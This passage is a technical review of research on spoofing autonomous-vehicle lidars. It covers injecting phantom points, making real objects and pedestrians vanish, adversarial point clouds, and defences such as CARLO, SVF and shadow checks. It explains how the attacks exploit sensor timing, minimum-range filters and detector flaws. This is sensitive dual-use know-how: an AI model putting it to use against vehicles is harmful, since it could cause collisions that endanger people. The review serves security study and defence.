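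Shin and colleagues began with a weak light source in a basement, where any point beyond the walls had to be false. False points appeared at random distances across as much as 20° of the view. The team supposed that the added light had raised the background almost to the detection threshold, so that ordinary fluctuations crossed it. A stronger source blinded the lidar in one sector and also produced some false points. A 41 by 42 cm metal plate that the team had placed in front of the sensor disappeared from the point cloud.

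Sato and colleagues later reported that this effect lasted under four seconds and considered the attack of little use against real vehicles. The plate had about a sixteenth of the area of the back of a car. Still, the attack was an early example of removing points, which differs physically from moving them along their beams. A simulation of saturation has to delete the returns in a wedge of the scene and scatter some noise, and a model that only displaces points would not reproduce this.

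When strong light struck the VLP-16's curved cover at an angle, false points appeared away from the direction of the source, which complicates the rule about direction. Shin and colleagues thought the cover was bending or reflecting the light inward, but they could not take the sensor apart to confirm this. They expected pulses to behave the same way but did not test this.

### Defences and their costs

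Both papers discussed redundant sensors. Petit and colleagues suggested using lidars at different wavelengths, because an attacker would find it harder to spoof two at once, but some wavelengths have a shorter range. They also suggested that cars compare measurements by radio, although a dishonest neighbour could then send false data. Shin and colleagues objected that extra lidars raise the price of the car, protect only the area where their views overlap, and can be blinded together. They also distrusted a mix of sensor types, because other researchers had already jammed or deceived radars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. But those experiments attacked sensors one at a time, which weakens the objection, because a car that cross-checks its sensors fails only if several give false readings that agree. Petit and colleagues left attacks on multiple sensors to future work.

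Random probing makes a lidar's pulses harder to predict, and the synchronised attack relies on predicting them. Petit and colleagues proposed varying the interval between pulses, but noted that a rotating lidar requires a constant speed and the exact angle of every shot. Shin and colleagues rejected random changes of direction because they would wear out the moving parts and slow the updates. They preferred to keep the rotation steady and vary the firing times slightly by electronic control, which they expected to have little effect on performance.

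Templeton thought a few nanoseconds of variation in pulse timing would make a ghost object "explode into a cloud of noise". But by time of flight, a 3 ns shift moves a point by only 45 cm, which would blur a ghost car without scattering it. No amount of variation affects a simple relay, because it waits for the actual pulse and doesn't need to predict it. Shin and colleagues accepted that a spoofer could still create a single point behind itself.

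Petit and colleagues also suggested that the lidar sometimes skip a pulse but still check for a return, since a signal that arrives when no pulse was sent may indicate an attack. This loses a few measurements, which they thought acceptable at 50 scans a second. Shin and colleagues were sceptical of a similar published defence, PyCRA, which switches a sensor's transmitter off at random moments. They argued that PyCRA assumes a fixed path between transmitter and receiver, while a lidar's echoes can come from any distance.

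Two of the defences proposed in 2015 would reduce the lidar's performance. Measuring each direction four times and discarding inconsistent results would cut a 50 Hz lidar to 12.5 Hz, and it would help only against unsynchronised pulses. Shortening the period in which the lidar accepts echoes after each shot would leave less time for false ones, but it would also shorten the lidar's range. The LUX 3 needs 1.33 µs to cover 200 m, so halving that period would halve its range to 100 m.

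Petit and colleagues noticed that the LUX 3 did not code its pulses, but they did not propose coding them. Shin and colleagues did, with the form of the pulse changing at random. This prevents false points nearer to the lidar than the spoofer is, because an attacker can't copy a pulse that the lidar hasn't sent yet. It fails against a relay, which returns the lidar's own code. Shin and colleagues mention no drawbacks of coding, though Templeton mentioned more complicated electronics and the fixed total power available for the pulses. That power is limited for eye safety, so longer codes reduce the lidar's range.

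Shin and colleagues had no real defence against saturation. A lidar could easily detect that it was being blinded, and the car could ignore that direction and pull over, but this might itself be dangerous on a crowded road. A narrower receiving angle would shrink the blind sector and reduce the number of injected points. The VLP-16 turns by at most 0.0048° in the 667 ns it has to wait for an echo, so in theory its 2° receiving angle was some 400 times wider than necessary. However, narrowing the angle makes the receiver less sensitive, and manufacturers need some margin for imperfect alignment.

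Neither team built any of these defences. Sato and colleagues later tested lidars that used timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting, and found that these defences gave less protection than earlier researchers had assumed.

### Ten points and no detector

Shin and colleagues argued that ten points could be enough to cause an accident. An object 2° wide at 55 m is 1.9 m across, about the width of a car, and the UK Highway Code gives 55 m as the braking distance at 60 mph. They wrote that a self-driving car would therefore have to brake or swerve at once, with no time to check whether the points were real.

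The argument is at least plausible at that distance. The VLP-16's rows are 2° apart, which is 1.9 m at 55 m, so a real car would usually get a single row of about 20 points at the resolution the team used, and a line of ten is not absurdly few. At 10 m, a real car would get around 400 points in four rows, and ten false points would span 35 cm. Whether software would brake for ten false points at either distance depends on how it groups and classifies points, which the experiment did not test. Velodyne supplied no recognition software for its sensors, and the team found no suitable substitute.

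Petit and colleagues did feed their false walls to a tracker, but it was ibeo's built-in one, and they had no documentation of how it worked. Neither paper tested a neural network of the kind self-driving cars use to find objects. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) credited both papers with showing that an attacker could inject points, but found that nobody had thoroughly studied the security of the perception software that receives them.

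## From digital point changes to spoofing limits, 2018 to 2020

While Petit, Shin and their colleagues were putting false points into lidars, machine-learning researchers were fooling neural networks without interfering with a sensor. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Most of this work concerned photographs until *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) applied the idea to networks that process 3D points. Spoofing researchers soon ran similar searches for alterations that would fool a network, but they had to change which alterations they allowed.

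### Moving and adding points in a file

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet, a network that names the object in a point cloud. Their objects came from ModelNet40, a public collection of 12,311 computer-drawn shapes such as chairs, bottles and aeroplanes. They spread 1,024 points over the whole surface of each shape and scaled it to fit inside a ball of radius 1. For each object they picked a wrong category and looked for the smallest change that would make PointNet choose it:

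minimise *D*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *F*(*x*′) = *t*′

Here *x* is the original point cloud, *x*′ the altered one, *F* the network, *t*′ the wrong category and *D* a measure of the change. Solving this directly is difficult, so they gave the optimiser a single quantity to reduce:

minimise *f*(*x*′) + λ*D*(*x*, *x*′)

The term *f* is how far the wrong category's score falls below the best competing score, and it is zero once the wrong category scores highest. The weight λ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises larger changes.

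For shifted points, *D* is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points moved. Added points have no original position, so Xiang and colleagues measured how far each one lay from the nearest original point. The Hausdorff measure is the square of the largest such distance, and the Chamfer measure is the average of the squared distances. If three added points lie 1, 1 and 4 cm from their nearest original points, the Hausdorff value is 16 cm² and the Chamfer value is 6 cm². A few stray points therefore raise the Chamfer value less than the Hausdorff value.

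PointNet gave the chosen wrong answer in all 2,250 trials, whether the team shifted points or added them. The shifts had an average L2 norm of 0.30. If all 1,024 points moved equally, each moved by 0.30/√1024, or just under 1% of the ball's radius. On a shape the size of a car, that is about 2 cm. When adding points, the team needed an average of 88 under the Hausdorff measure and 51 under the Chamfer measure. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) later showed an example that changed only 15 of 1,024 points.

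The altered point clouds rarely fooled other networks. Clouds with shifted points misled PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, 3.9% of the time, and a second copy of PointNet, trained from a different random start, 5.5% of the time. Such small changes seem to depend on the details of one trained network, and an attacker on the road would probably not have a copy of the target car's network.

An attacker cannot reproduce these changes on a lidar, because the sensor records points only along its beams. Suppose a beam pointing straight ahead hits a car 10 m away, at coordinates (10, 0, 0) in metres, and the optimiser moves that point 5 cm to the left, to (10, 0.05, 0). Seen from the lidar, the new position is 0.29° left of straight ahead. The Hesai sensor described earlier measures every 0.18°, so its nearest beams point 0.18° and 0.36° to the left, and neither passes through the new position.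 A false echo could move the original point along its beam, for example to (9.95, 0, 0), but not sideways.

Adding a point can also violate the sensor's geometry. If the optimiser puts one at (8, 0, 0) and leaves the original at (10, 0, 0), the same beam has two returns. A sensor that keeps one return per beam cannot output both, and a solid surface at 8 m would have hidden the car behind it.

The L2 norm also ranks these changes in the wrong order for a lidar. Moving the point 5 cm sideways scores 0.05 and moving it 5 m along its beam scores 5, but only the second is possible for a spoofer. The measures were meant to keep a change unnoticeable to a person. As Sun and colleagues pointed out, people don't look at a car's point clouds, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the change from them.

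Xiang and colleagues did not present their work as a lidar attack, and they wrote in a footnote that how to add the points in the real world was still an open question. Their point clouds also covered the backs and undersides of objects, which a lidar cannot scan from one position.

### Searching within a spoofer's limits

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) based their limits on what a real spoofer could do. They reproduced the Korean team's synchronised attack on the same type of lidar, the VLP-16, in an indoor laboratory. They produced about 100 false points across all 16 rows and 8° of the sensor's rotation, compared with the earlier team's ten. About 60 of the 100 were stable.

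They then tested the false points on Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by digitally adding them to lidar scans that Baidu had recorded on local roads in Sunnyvale, California. They first replayed the recorded false points unchanged, including some from the Korean team, and then placed the recordings at 100 different angles around the car. Finally, they generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each, 4 to 6 m away. Apollo didn't report a phantom in any of these tests. The random patterns contained more points than the spoofer could place reliably, so a shortage of points cannot fully explain why the attacks failed.

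Apollo's detector divides the area around the car into an overhead grid of 512 by 512 cells. It describes each cell by eight numbers, including how many points it contains and their average and greatest height. The network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle, and the software groups likely cells into objects. The team looked for a pattern that would push these probabilities up, using an attack they called Adv-LiDAR:

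minimise *L*(*x* ⊕ *t*′; *M*) subject to *T*′ ∈ *A*

*T*′ is a set of false points, and *t*′ is that set converted to grid form. The symbol ⊕ merges *t*′ with *x*, the grid from the real scan, and *M* is the network. The loss *L* falls as the network's confidence in an obstacle at the chosen place rises. *A* is the set of patterns that the spoofer can produce. Restricting patterns to *A* replaces the distance measure *D*, so a pattern in *A* may differ from the original scan by any amount.

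When false points are merged with real ones, each grid cell's values have to be recalculated from all the points in it. If a cell holds four road points at height zero and two false points are added at 0.9 m, the cell has six points with an average height of 0.3 m. The network doesn't receive the individual heights, so it can't distinguish the road points from the false ones. Apollo detected one pattern of 20 false points as an obstacle of 283 points because it counted ground returns as part of the obstacle. Cao and colleagues proposed removing ground returns before detection, or giving the network more height information.

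The search adjusted a pattern recorded from the spoofer as a whole, rather than point by point, by rotating it around the lidar, moving it nearer or further and changing its height. An ordinary optimiser, which makes small adjustments, often got stuck in one of the many shallow local minima of *L*, so the team started it from many different positions and angles.

With 60 false points, Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead of the car in about 75% of trials. This often-repeated figure applies only to the largest number of points tested, and the average over 20, 40 and 60 points was 43.3%. The paper gives the ordinary optimiser's average as 30% in one place and 18.9% in another, so it is unclear how much the extra starting points helped. All 300 test scans came from a single 30-second drive, so many must have looked alike.

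Patterns that worked on one scan usually kept working as the car moved. Over the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds, the 60-point patterns succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. The team also repeated the spoofing in the laboratory and applied the same adjustments to the new recordings. The attack succeeded in 82% to 90% of these cases, so it didn't need every false point to be in exactly the same place each time.

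The constraint *A* brought the attack much closer to real sensor behaviour, but the adjustments followed it only roughly. They moved each pattern as a rigid shape, while the false points in a physical attack move along separate beams that meet at the lidar. A pattern 8° wide at 10 m is 1.4 m across. If its points move along their beams to 5 m, it shrinks to 0.7 m, but a rigid copy stays 1.4 m across and fills 16°, twice the angle the spoofer had achieved. The team also added the false points without deleting the true points behind them. By the definitions used here, Adv-LiDAR falls somewhere between a digital perturbation and a sensor-model test.

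### What the light did and what the software did

The Adv-LiDAR study physically spoofed a lidar at only one stage, when it produced false points on a VLP-16 indoors. The road scans came from a different lidar, the 64-row Velodyne HDL-64E. Cao and colleagues expected the attack to extend to the HDL-64E because the two lidars work on similar principles. That is plausible, but they did not test the spoofer on that sensor.

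The driving results came from Apollo's simulator. When the team fed in a series of successful patterns, the simulated car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. In a second scenario, a phantom held the car at a traffic light after the light turned green. Apollo can drive around obstacles, but only from a minimum distance, which is 15 m by default for stationary ones. These phantoms were too close, so the car stopped.

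Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², or 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. Most road cars cannot brake that hard. The simulator had no physics engine and moved the car exactly as the planner commanded, so the result shows only that the planner commanded a stop. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown the attack working on a road, where the spoofer would have to stay aimed at a moving lidar.

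They also assumed that the attacker had full access to the target's network and software. That assumption mattered because when Sun and colleagues later made 20 Adv-LiDAR patterns that fooled a newer version of Apollo, none worked on either of the two other detectors they tried.

### Sparse cars at close range

A real car directly ahead has about 2,000 points in the KITTI recordings, so it was odd that a detector could mistake 60 points for one. Sun and colleagues looked for the reason in what detectors learn from ordinary traffic. A detector has to recognise many cars from only a few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. The number of points on a given car falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car with 2,000 points at 6 m would have about 2,000 × (6/30)², or 80, at 30 m.

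Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors would accept these sparse patterns as cars anywhere, even where no real car could look so sparse. They took the lidar points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 m away in the KITTI dataset, and moved them to an open space 5 to 8 m ahead of the lidar. They tested three detectors of different designs: the overhead-view Apollo 5.0, the voxel-based PointPillars and the point-based PointRCNN. All three detected every moved car, and their confidence scores hardly changed.

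Moving the points breaks two rules of geometry. A half-hidden car must have something in front of it, but there was nothing in front of the new position. A solid car nearby must also stop the beams that hit it, yet most beams went straight through. The detectors had learned to infer a whole car from whatever part was visible, without checking for anything that would hide the rest. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the way these networks mostly combine information from nearby points, while the object hiding the car may be many metres away from it. Some designs also discard an object's distance or give it little weight.

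This gave the team an attack that required no knowledge of the target network. They prepared 100 patterns from partly hidden cars in KITTI and another 100 by simulating a lidar scan of a computer model of a car. Each pattern had at most 200 points, the most their improved spoofer could place stably on a VLP-16 within a 10° arc of the sensor's rotation. They then moved each point to its nearest beam and cut off whatever exceeded the spoofer's limits, which corrected most of the rigid-shape problem in Adv-LiDAR. They ran this sensor-model test on about 15,000 KITTI scans.

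A trial counted as a success if the detector reported a vehicle at the intended place with a confidence above its normal threshold. This criterion doesn't require an accurate bounding box, so it is easier to meet than KITTI's standard for a correct detection. Success rates exceeded 80% on all three detectors when the pattern had more than 60 points, and levelled off at around 85% when it had more than 80.

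Sun and colleagues produced only two of the patterns with light, using a spoofer in their laboratory. One had 140 points and the other had 47. They inserted the recordings into KITTI scans, and the success rates were 88% on Apollo 5.0, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. This is useful evidence that the patterns still work despite the spoofer's errors of about 10 cm, but two patterns on one sensor are a very small sample.

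Apollo 5.0, unlike the version that Cao and colleagues had tested, also accepted many of the false points that the team had not specially arranged. The other two detectors mostly rejected them. The failure of blind replay in 2019, which had motivated the search for patterns, was therefore partly due to the version of Apollo tested.

With more training, PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate on normal scenes, but the attack also succeeded more often. Sun and colleagues then added sparse fake cars to the training data so that the networks could learn to reject them. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 70% on PointPillars and from 88% to 80% on PointRCNN, but both networks lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on the hardest real cars, apparently because they had become more likely to reject any sparse car, real or fake.

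### Checking for occlusion and free space

CARLO, the first of Sun and colleagues' two defences, is a separate program for checking the output of a detector that ignores occlusion. It tests whether each box the detector draws could contain a solid object, and it leaves the detector unchanged.

Its quick test counts the beams that seem to pass through the box. Take the cone of space that runs from the lidar through the box and beyond. The ratio is

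*g* = (points behind the box)/(all points in the cone).

Suppose the cone contains 400 points, with 60 false points in the box and 340 true points on the road and buildings behind it. Then *g* is 340/400, or 0.85. A real car would block most of the beams that reached the road and buildings, so *g* would be small.

The slower test divides the box into cells 25 cm across and marks a cell as free if a beam has crossed it. Beams can't pass through a real car, so most of the cells in its box should not be marked free, whereas most of the cells around a sparse phantom are. This test separates real and fake cars more cleanly, but it took about 100 milliseconds per car, as long as a whole frame at ten frames a second. CARLO therefore runs the quick test first and uses the slow one only for uncertain cases, which brought the average down to 8.5 milliseconds.

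The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the network. It first arranges the scan as a picture from the lidar's position, with vertical and horizontal angle as its axes. In this view, a half-hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, and the points of a sparse phantom are mixed with those of the background. One network uses the picture to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. A normal detector then receives the 3D points along with these probabilities. Sun and colleagues found that two existing designs that combined the views differently were as easy to fool as ordinary PointPillars, because their output depended mostly on the 3D information.

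| Defence | Detectors tested | Average attack success | Success at the largest point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apollo 5.0, PointPillars, PointRCNN | about 80% | over 95% |
| CARLO | Apollo 5.0, PointPillars, PointRCNN | 5.5% | under 9.5% |
| SVF | PointPillars, PointRCNN | 2.3% | under 4.5% |

CARLO barely reduced accuracy. About 0.5% of the boxes it rejected were real cars, all at least 40 m away, and it also removed some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a vehicle. SVF requires retraining, and on KITTI's moderately difficult cars it reduced average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% for PointRCNN.

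Sun and colleagues also attacked both defences with patterns designed to defeat them, and these attacks rarely succeeded. But the attacks could only adjust a pattern as a whole, as in Adv-LiDAR, and the false points were still few. The team had also set CARLO's thresholds using 600 fake cars from the same simulation that supplied half of the test patterns. The low success rates are convincing for sparse phantoms in the open, the case the defences were built for.

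In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues rebuilt CARLO and SVF and confirmed that they worked well at 5 to 8 m in open space. They then simulated phantoms on the same line of sight as a real car, either behind or in front of it. At least 92% of the successful phantoms got past CARLO on each of seven detectors, and 90% got past a version of PointPillars with SVF. In this arrangement, few beams pass through the phantom's box, so CARLO loses its main evidence.

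CARLO could also create a new kind of error by rejecting real cars. Hallyburton and colleagues added random false points behind a real car, which made lidar beams appear to pass through it. When the car was 50 m away, CARLO rejected it in more than 40% of attempts. CARLO was not designed for removal attacks either. *You Can't See Me* (2022) found that it did not stop them and caused some additional missed detections.

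### How few is a few?

Adv-LiDAR and the occlusion attack were both based on the assumption that a spoofer can place too few points to imitate a complete car nearby, and so has to exploit a flaw in the network. This assumption matters more for the defences, CARLO and SVF, than for the attacks. An attack that works with 60 points would presumably remain possible for someone who could place more, but a defence designed to detect sparse phantoms may fail against a dense one.

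The evidence for a low limit was thin even in 2020. On the VLP-16, the number of false points had risen from ten in 2017 to about 60 stable ones in 2019 and 200 in 2020. The sensor had not changed, but research teams had improved their equipment, so the counts reflected the spoofing equipment more than the lidar. Cao and colleagues themselves wrote that more advanced equipment might raise the maximum. In 2015, Petit and colleagues had already put at least 200 points into the LUX 3.

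The usual comparison of 60 false points with 2,000 true ones also exaggerates the gap, because the false points came from a 16-row lidar and the true ones from a 64-row lidar. The 16-row VLP-16 has rows 2° apart and, at ten turns a second, takes a measurement about every 0.2° horizontally. A car 6 m away would return roughly seven rows of 85 points, or about 600 in total. On that sensor, 200 false points would be about a third of the car's total, instead of the tenth suggested by the 2,000-point figure. Cao and colleagues argued that a spoofer could not fill more rows on a 64-row lidar than on a 16-row one, which would justify the larger gap, but they had not tested this.

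Distance weakens the premise further. By the square rule above, a car at 30 m has about 80 points in a KITTI scan and is about 3.4° wide, both within the limits Sun and colleagues assumed for their spoofer. At this range a phantom doesn't have to be abnormally sparse, so there may be no flaw for it to exploit. Consistent with this, Hallyburton and colleagues found that phantoms at 30 m in open space fooled the detectors about as often with CARLO as without it. The premise applied only to objects close to the car, which both attack studies chose because such objects force an immediate reaction.

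For close objects, the limit on spoofing held until Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000 points on a VLP-16. They concluded that an attacker does not always need a flaw in the detector, and that defences that rely on spoofers being weak can be ineffective. This can happen because, on a lidar that keeps one return per beam, every false point replaces the true point behind it. As a phantom becomes denser, fewer beams appear to pass through its box, and CARLO's measurements of it approach those of a real car.

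Sun and colleagues had anticipated this. Early in their paper they describe the physical rules behind CARLO as "highly difficult, if not impossible, for attackers to break", but in their discussion of limitations they concede that the defences may fail as spoofers improve. They write that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points in a realistic arrangement, the detection software would arguably have no way to recognise the fake, and the car should make an emergency stop. Stopping is a reasonable choice for safety, but it is also the attacker's goal in the braking scenario.

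A stronger spoofer doesn't change the finding that three quite different networks accepted cars that could not exist where they appeared. But researchers now consider it realistic for a spoofer to inject more points. In *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for detectors under simulated spoofing, the easy level uses 100 to 200 injected points, and the hardest uses up to 1,000.

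## Making real objects disappear, 2021 to 2023

Until 2020, research on spoofing object detectors was mostly about phantom cars. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) studied hiding real objects instead. They argued that this was more dangerous because a car that misses a real object is more likely to have a fatal collision than one that stops for a phantom. They did not measure either risk, and a sudden stop in fast traffic can also kill, but their argument is hard to dispute when the hidden object is a pedestrian in the road.

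Other researchers had already hidden cars from detectors by putting specially shaped objects on the cars' roofs. Spoofing can make an object disappear without anyone touching it.

### Moving points out of the box

On a lidar that keeps one return per beam, the 2021 attack uses false echoes from behind an object to move the object's points back until they fall outside its box. Hau and colleagues simulated this on the 3,769 scans of KITTI's validation set. On each object, they chose up to 200 points at random within a 10° arc, the limit that Sun and colleagues had reported, and moved them back by random distances. This was a sensor-model test because the points stayed on their beams, but Hau and colleagues did not test the attack on hardware.

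The table gives average precision for objects that KITTI rates as moderately difficult.

| Detector | Object | No attack | 10 points moved | 60 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | Car | 78.6 | 65.1 | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| PointRCNN | Pedestrian | 54.9 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| PointRCNN | Cyclist | 56.3 | 39.0 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| Point-GNN | Car | 88.8 | 78.3 | 53.7 | 28.0 |
| Point-GNN | Pedestrian | 70.3 | 70.3 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
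| Point-GNN | Cyclist | 64.4 | 64.2 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

Moving ten points lowered PointRCNN's performance on pedestrians by 12 percentage points but barely affected Point-GNN, which treats the point cloud as a network of linked points. With ten points moved, the attack's effect depends on how much weight a detector gives to the moved points and to those that remain.

The 200-point results are less informative about the detectors. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, had counted the points on objects in KITTI and found averages of 206 for pedestrians and 174 for cyclists. An attacker who can move 200 points can therefore remove almost all the points from the average pedestrian, and no lidar-only detector could be expected to detect the pedestrian from the few that remain. The counts also help explain why the attack had little effect on objects within about 11 m. A pedestrian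 5 to 10 m away has 455 points on average, so more than half would stay in place.

### Returns that are too close to keep

The attack in *You Can't See Me* exploits a rule in the sensor. Its first author, Yulong Cao, had also led the Adv-LiDAR study.

Spinning lidars have a minimum range, usually between 5 cm and 1 m, below which their measurements are unreliable. Very close returns may also come from rain or the car's own roof. The sensor discards these close returns, and the software that reads the sensor and the driving software may each apply its own cut-off as well. The VLP-16 discards points within 40 cm, and Apollo's default for the same sensor is 90 cm.

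This filtering is sensible, and so is the default of keeping only the strongest return, since strong echoes usually come from nearby objects. Together, the two rules fail when a strong false echo appears to come from inside the minimum range. The sensor discards the true echo and keeps the false one, which a filter then deletes, so the beam produces no point. In the 2021 attack, by contrast, the displaced points remained in the point cloud behind the object.

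The VLP-16 can also report two returns per beam, but real points vanished in that mode too. The team attributes this to false echoes so strong that the sensor registered nothing else.

Indoors, with the spoofer 2.5 m from a VLP-16, the team removed every point across about 45° of the sensor's view, or about 3,600 points per turn at 80 points per degree. Outdoors, they removed fewer points as the distance increased to 10 m, the furthest they tried, and fewer by day than at night. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a parked vehicle, 4 m in front of its lidar. While the pedestrian was in the affected sector, the detection software Autoware had no points left to group into an object.

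In 2017, Shin and colleagues made a metal plate vanish from lidar data by saturating the receiver, although the magazine Tech Briefs (2023) wrote that nobody had previously tricked a lidar into deleting data about obstacles. The newer attack is more selective, removing a chosen sector and leaving the rest of the scene intact.

### Detectors, a slow car and a simulated one

To measure the effect on detectors, the team returned to KITTI and chose 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles that Apollo recognised with high confidence. They then deleted the points in a widening wedge. PointPillars stopped detecting the vehicles when the wedge reached 6° and Apollo 5.0 when it reached 15°, although covering a vehicle completely took 24°. The choice of detector therefore mattered only while some of an object's points remained.

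The moving test used a real car, driven at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. The team attributes the lapses to imprecise aiming. At that speed a car covers 5 m in 3.6 seconds, so the test was short. It also measured only missing points, not how a self-driving car would respond. The result shows that the attack can work despite some movement, but it is weak evidence about traffic at normal speeds.

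For the driving consequences, the team ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, with a top speed of 32 km/h and perfect removal within the wedge. The simulated car accelerated towards pedestrians and stationary cars that it should have stopped for, and hit them. In some runs the obstacle was hidden for only 40% of the journey. A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of

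*d* = *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop, so an obstacle that reappears any closer than this comes back too late. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) At 32 km/h, with firm braking of 6 m/s², the distance is about 6.6 m.

### A fault outside the network

Searching for changes to a network's input would not have revealed this fault. The input is the point cloud after filtering, and by then the false echo has been removed and the true one has been lost because of it. Any lidar detector will miss a pedestrian who has no points in the cloud. A digital search that could delete points freely would soon find this, but the result would be no evidence that such a deletion could happen on a road.

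Even a sensor model can miss the fault if it leaves out a stage. The patterns allowed in Adv-LiDAR only added points. A model that also replaced the true return on each beam, but had no minimum-range filter, would show a dense clump of points right in front of the sensor, which any software could detect. The simulation can produce the empty sector that the team recorded only if it includes the sensor's own filter and the filters in the software that follows it.

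The attacks also need different fixes, because retraining can make a detector less sensitive to a few displaced points, as in the 2021 attack, but can't make it detect a pedestrian who is absent from the data.

### Thousands of points

*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reported injecting up to 4,200 points, about 20 times the previous figure, in shapes chosen in advance. The study tested two ways of creating false objects and two ways of hiding real ones, using two commercial lidars and three detectors. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), one way of creating an object was to replay a recording of a real one, which requires no knowledge of the detector. The optimised versions used fewer points, arranged to fool the detector within the lidar's physical constraints.

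The replayed recordings matter more for the argument about testing. A recording with thousands of points can closely resemble an ordinary scan of an object, so the attack does not depend on a flaw in the network.

### Whether a camera helps

A camera should expose a phantom, since its image shows an empty road where the lidar detects a car. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this on the KITTI dataset with detectors that combine the two sensors. Phantoms placed without regard to the camera's view fooled three of the detectors less than 5% of the time, even though these had no added defence. A fourth, EPNET, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

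They then placed the false points in line with a real car. A camera measures direction well, but a single image does not determine distance. A car 1.8 m wide at 25 m fills the same part of the picture as an object 2.3 m wide at 32 m. The region of space that projects onto one box in the image is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. A false object anywhere inside that frustum is consistent with the image, and it passes the cross-check because the camera detects a real car in the same direction.

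In one example, a real car 25 m away had 238 lidar points, and the team added 20 false ones 7 m behind it. The fusion model Frustum-PointNet detected a car at the false points and none at the true position. The model allows only one object per frustum, so the false car replaced the real one.

For each of the seven detectors the team tried, nearly every car 15 to 40 m away had at least one arrangement of false points that produced a phantom. This result counts a car as vulnerable if any of many combinations of point number and distance worked, so it is an upper limit for an attacker who always picks the best combination, not an attack success rate in the usual sense. The team also drew some of its false points from a random cloud that spread sideways as well as in depth, the kind of off-beam noise that Sato and colleagues later criticised. In a hardware test on a VLP-16, the spoofer could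 place false points in line with a car and move them nearer or further, but the lidar and the spoofer were both stationary.

Hallyburton and colleagues also checked whether the errors would persist through tracking. In a simulated motorway scene, five successive false detections over one second made the car ahead seem to speed away. Adaptive cruise control would then close the gap to that car, whose speed hadn't changed. The tracker had a test for implausible jumps, but the false position shifted gradually enough to pass it.

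Cameras gave even less protection when the lidar points were missing. *You Can't See Me* tested its 200 KITTI objects on three fusion models, leaving the camera images unchanged.

| Fusion model | Pedestrians detected, before and after full removal | Vehicles detected, before and after full removal |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% → 4% | 72% → 6% |
| AVOD | 80% → 3% | 82% → 8% |
| Autoware | 63% → 0% | 44% → 0% |

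The designs explain much of this. Frustum-ConvNet finds candidates in the image but needs lidar points to place a 3D box. Autoware confirms an object only if the lidar and camera detections overlap by at least half. Requiring the sensors to agree is a good way to reject phantoms, but it also discards a pedestrian whom only the camera has detected. A system could instead act on either sensor alone, but then it would also brake for false detections from both. These results apply to three research and open-source designs, and a commercial car may combine its sensors differently.

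### Looking at shadows

Shadow-Catcher checks the ground behind each detected object. A solid object blocks the lidar's beams, so there should be an empty region behind it. In 120 KITTI scans, Hau and colleagues found such a shadow for 597 of 607 objects. By similar triangles, the shadow's length is

*l* = *dh*/(*H* − *h*),

where *d* is the distance to the far side of the object, *h* is the object's height and *H* is the lidar's. With the lidar 2 m above the road, a car 1.5 m tall whose far side is 8 m away casts a shadow 24 m long.

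Real shadows contain a few stray points, so the program gives each point a weight of

*w* = 2^(−*u*/α) × 2^(−*v*/α).

Here *u* runs from 0 at the near end of the shadow to 1 at the far end, *v* runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. Points on the centre line just behind the object count most. The program averages the weights, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and flags anything above 0.2 as suspicious. A second stage uses the way the points cluster to distinguish a phantom from a real object with false points behind it.

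In tests using objects' true bounding boxes, with phantom cars, cyclists and pedestrians 5 to 8 m ahead, Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the program and gave it boxes from actual detectors, it wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, depending on the detector, and missed 58% to 91% of phantoms aligned with a real car. Hallyburton's team noted that the original team had tuned Shadow-Catcher's settings on the test data, which would have made the first result look better.

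The program also assumes that a spoofer can place no more than 200 points, so its designers put the program's effective range at about 10 m. They acknowledged that no defence of this kind would work against a spoofer that could match the lidar's own point density. Within three years, *PLA-LiDAR* put the 200-point limit in doubt by reporting a spoofer that could place 4,200.

Shadows can also reveal missing objects. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, searched for shadows with no detected object in front of them. Their method looks for leftover points in front of the shadow, so it suits the 2021 attack, which leaves some of the object's points in place. In *You Can't See Me*, a rebuilt version of the method caught none of 80 complete removals, which left no such points.

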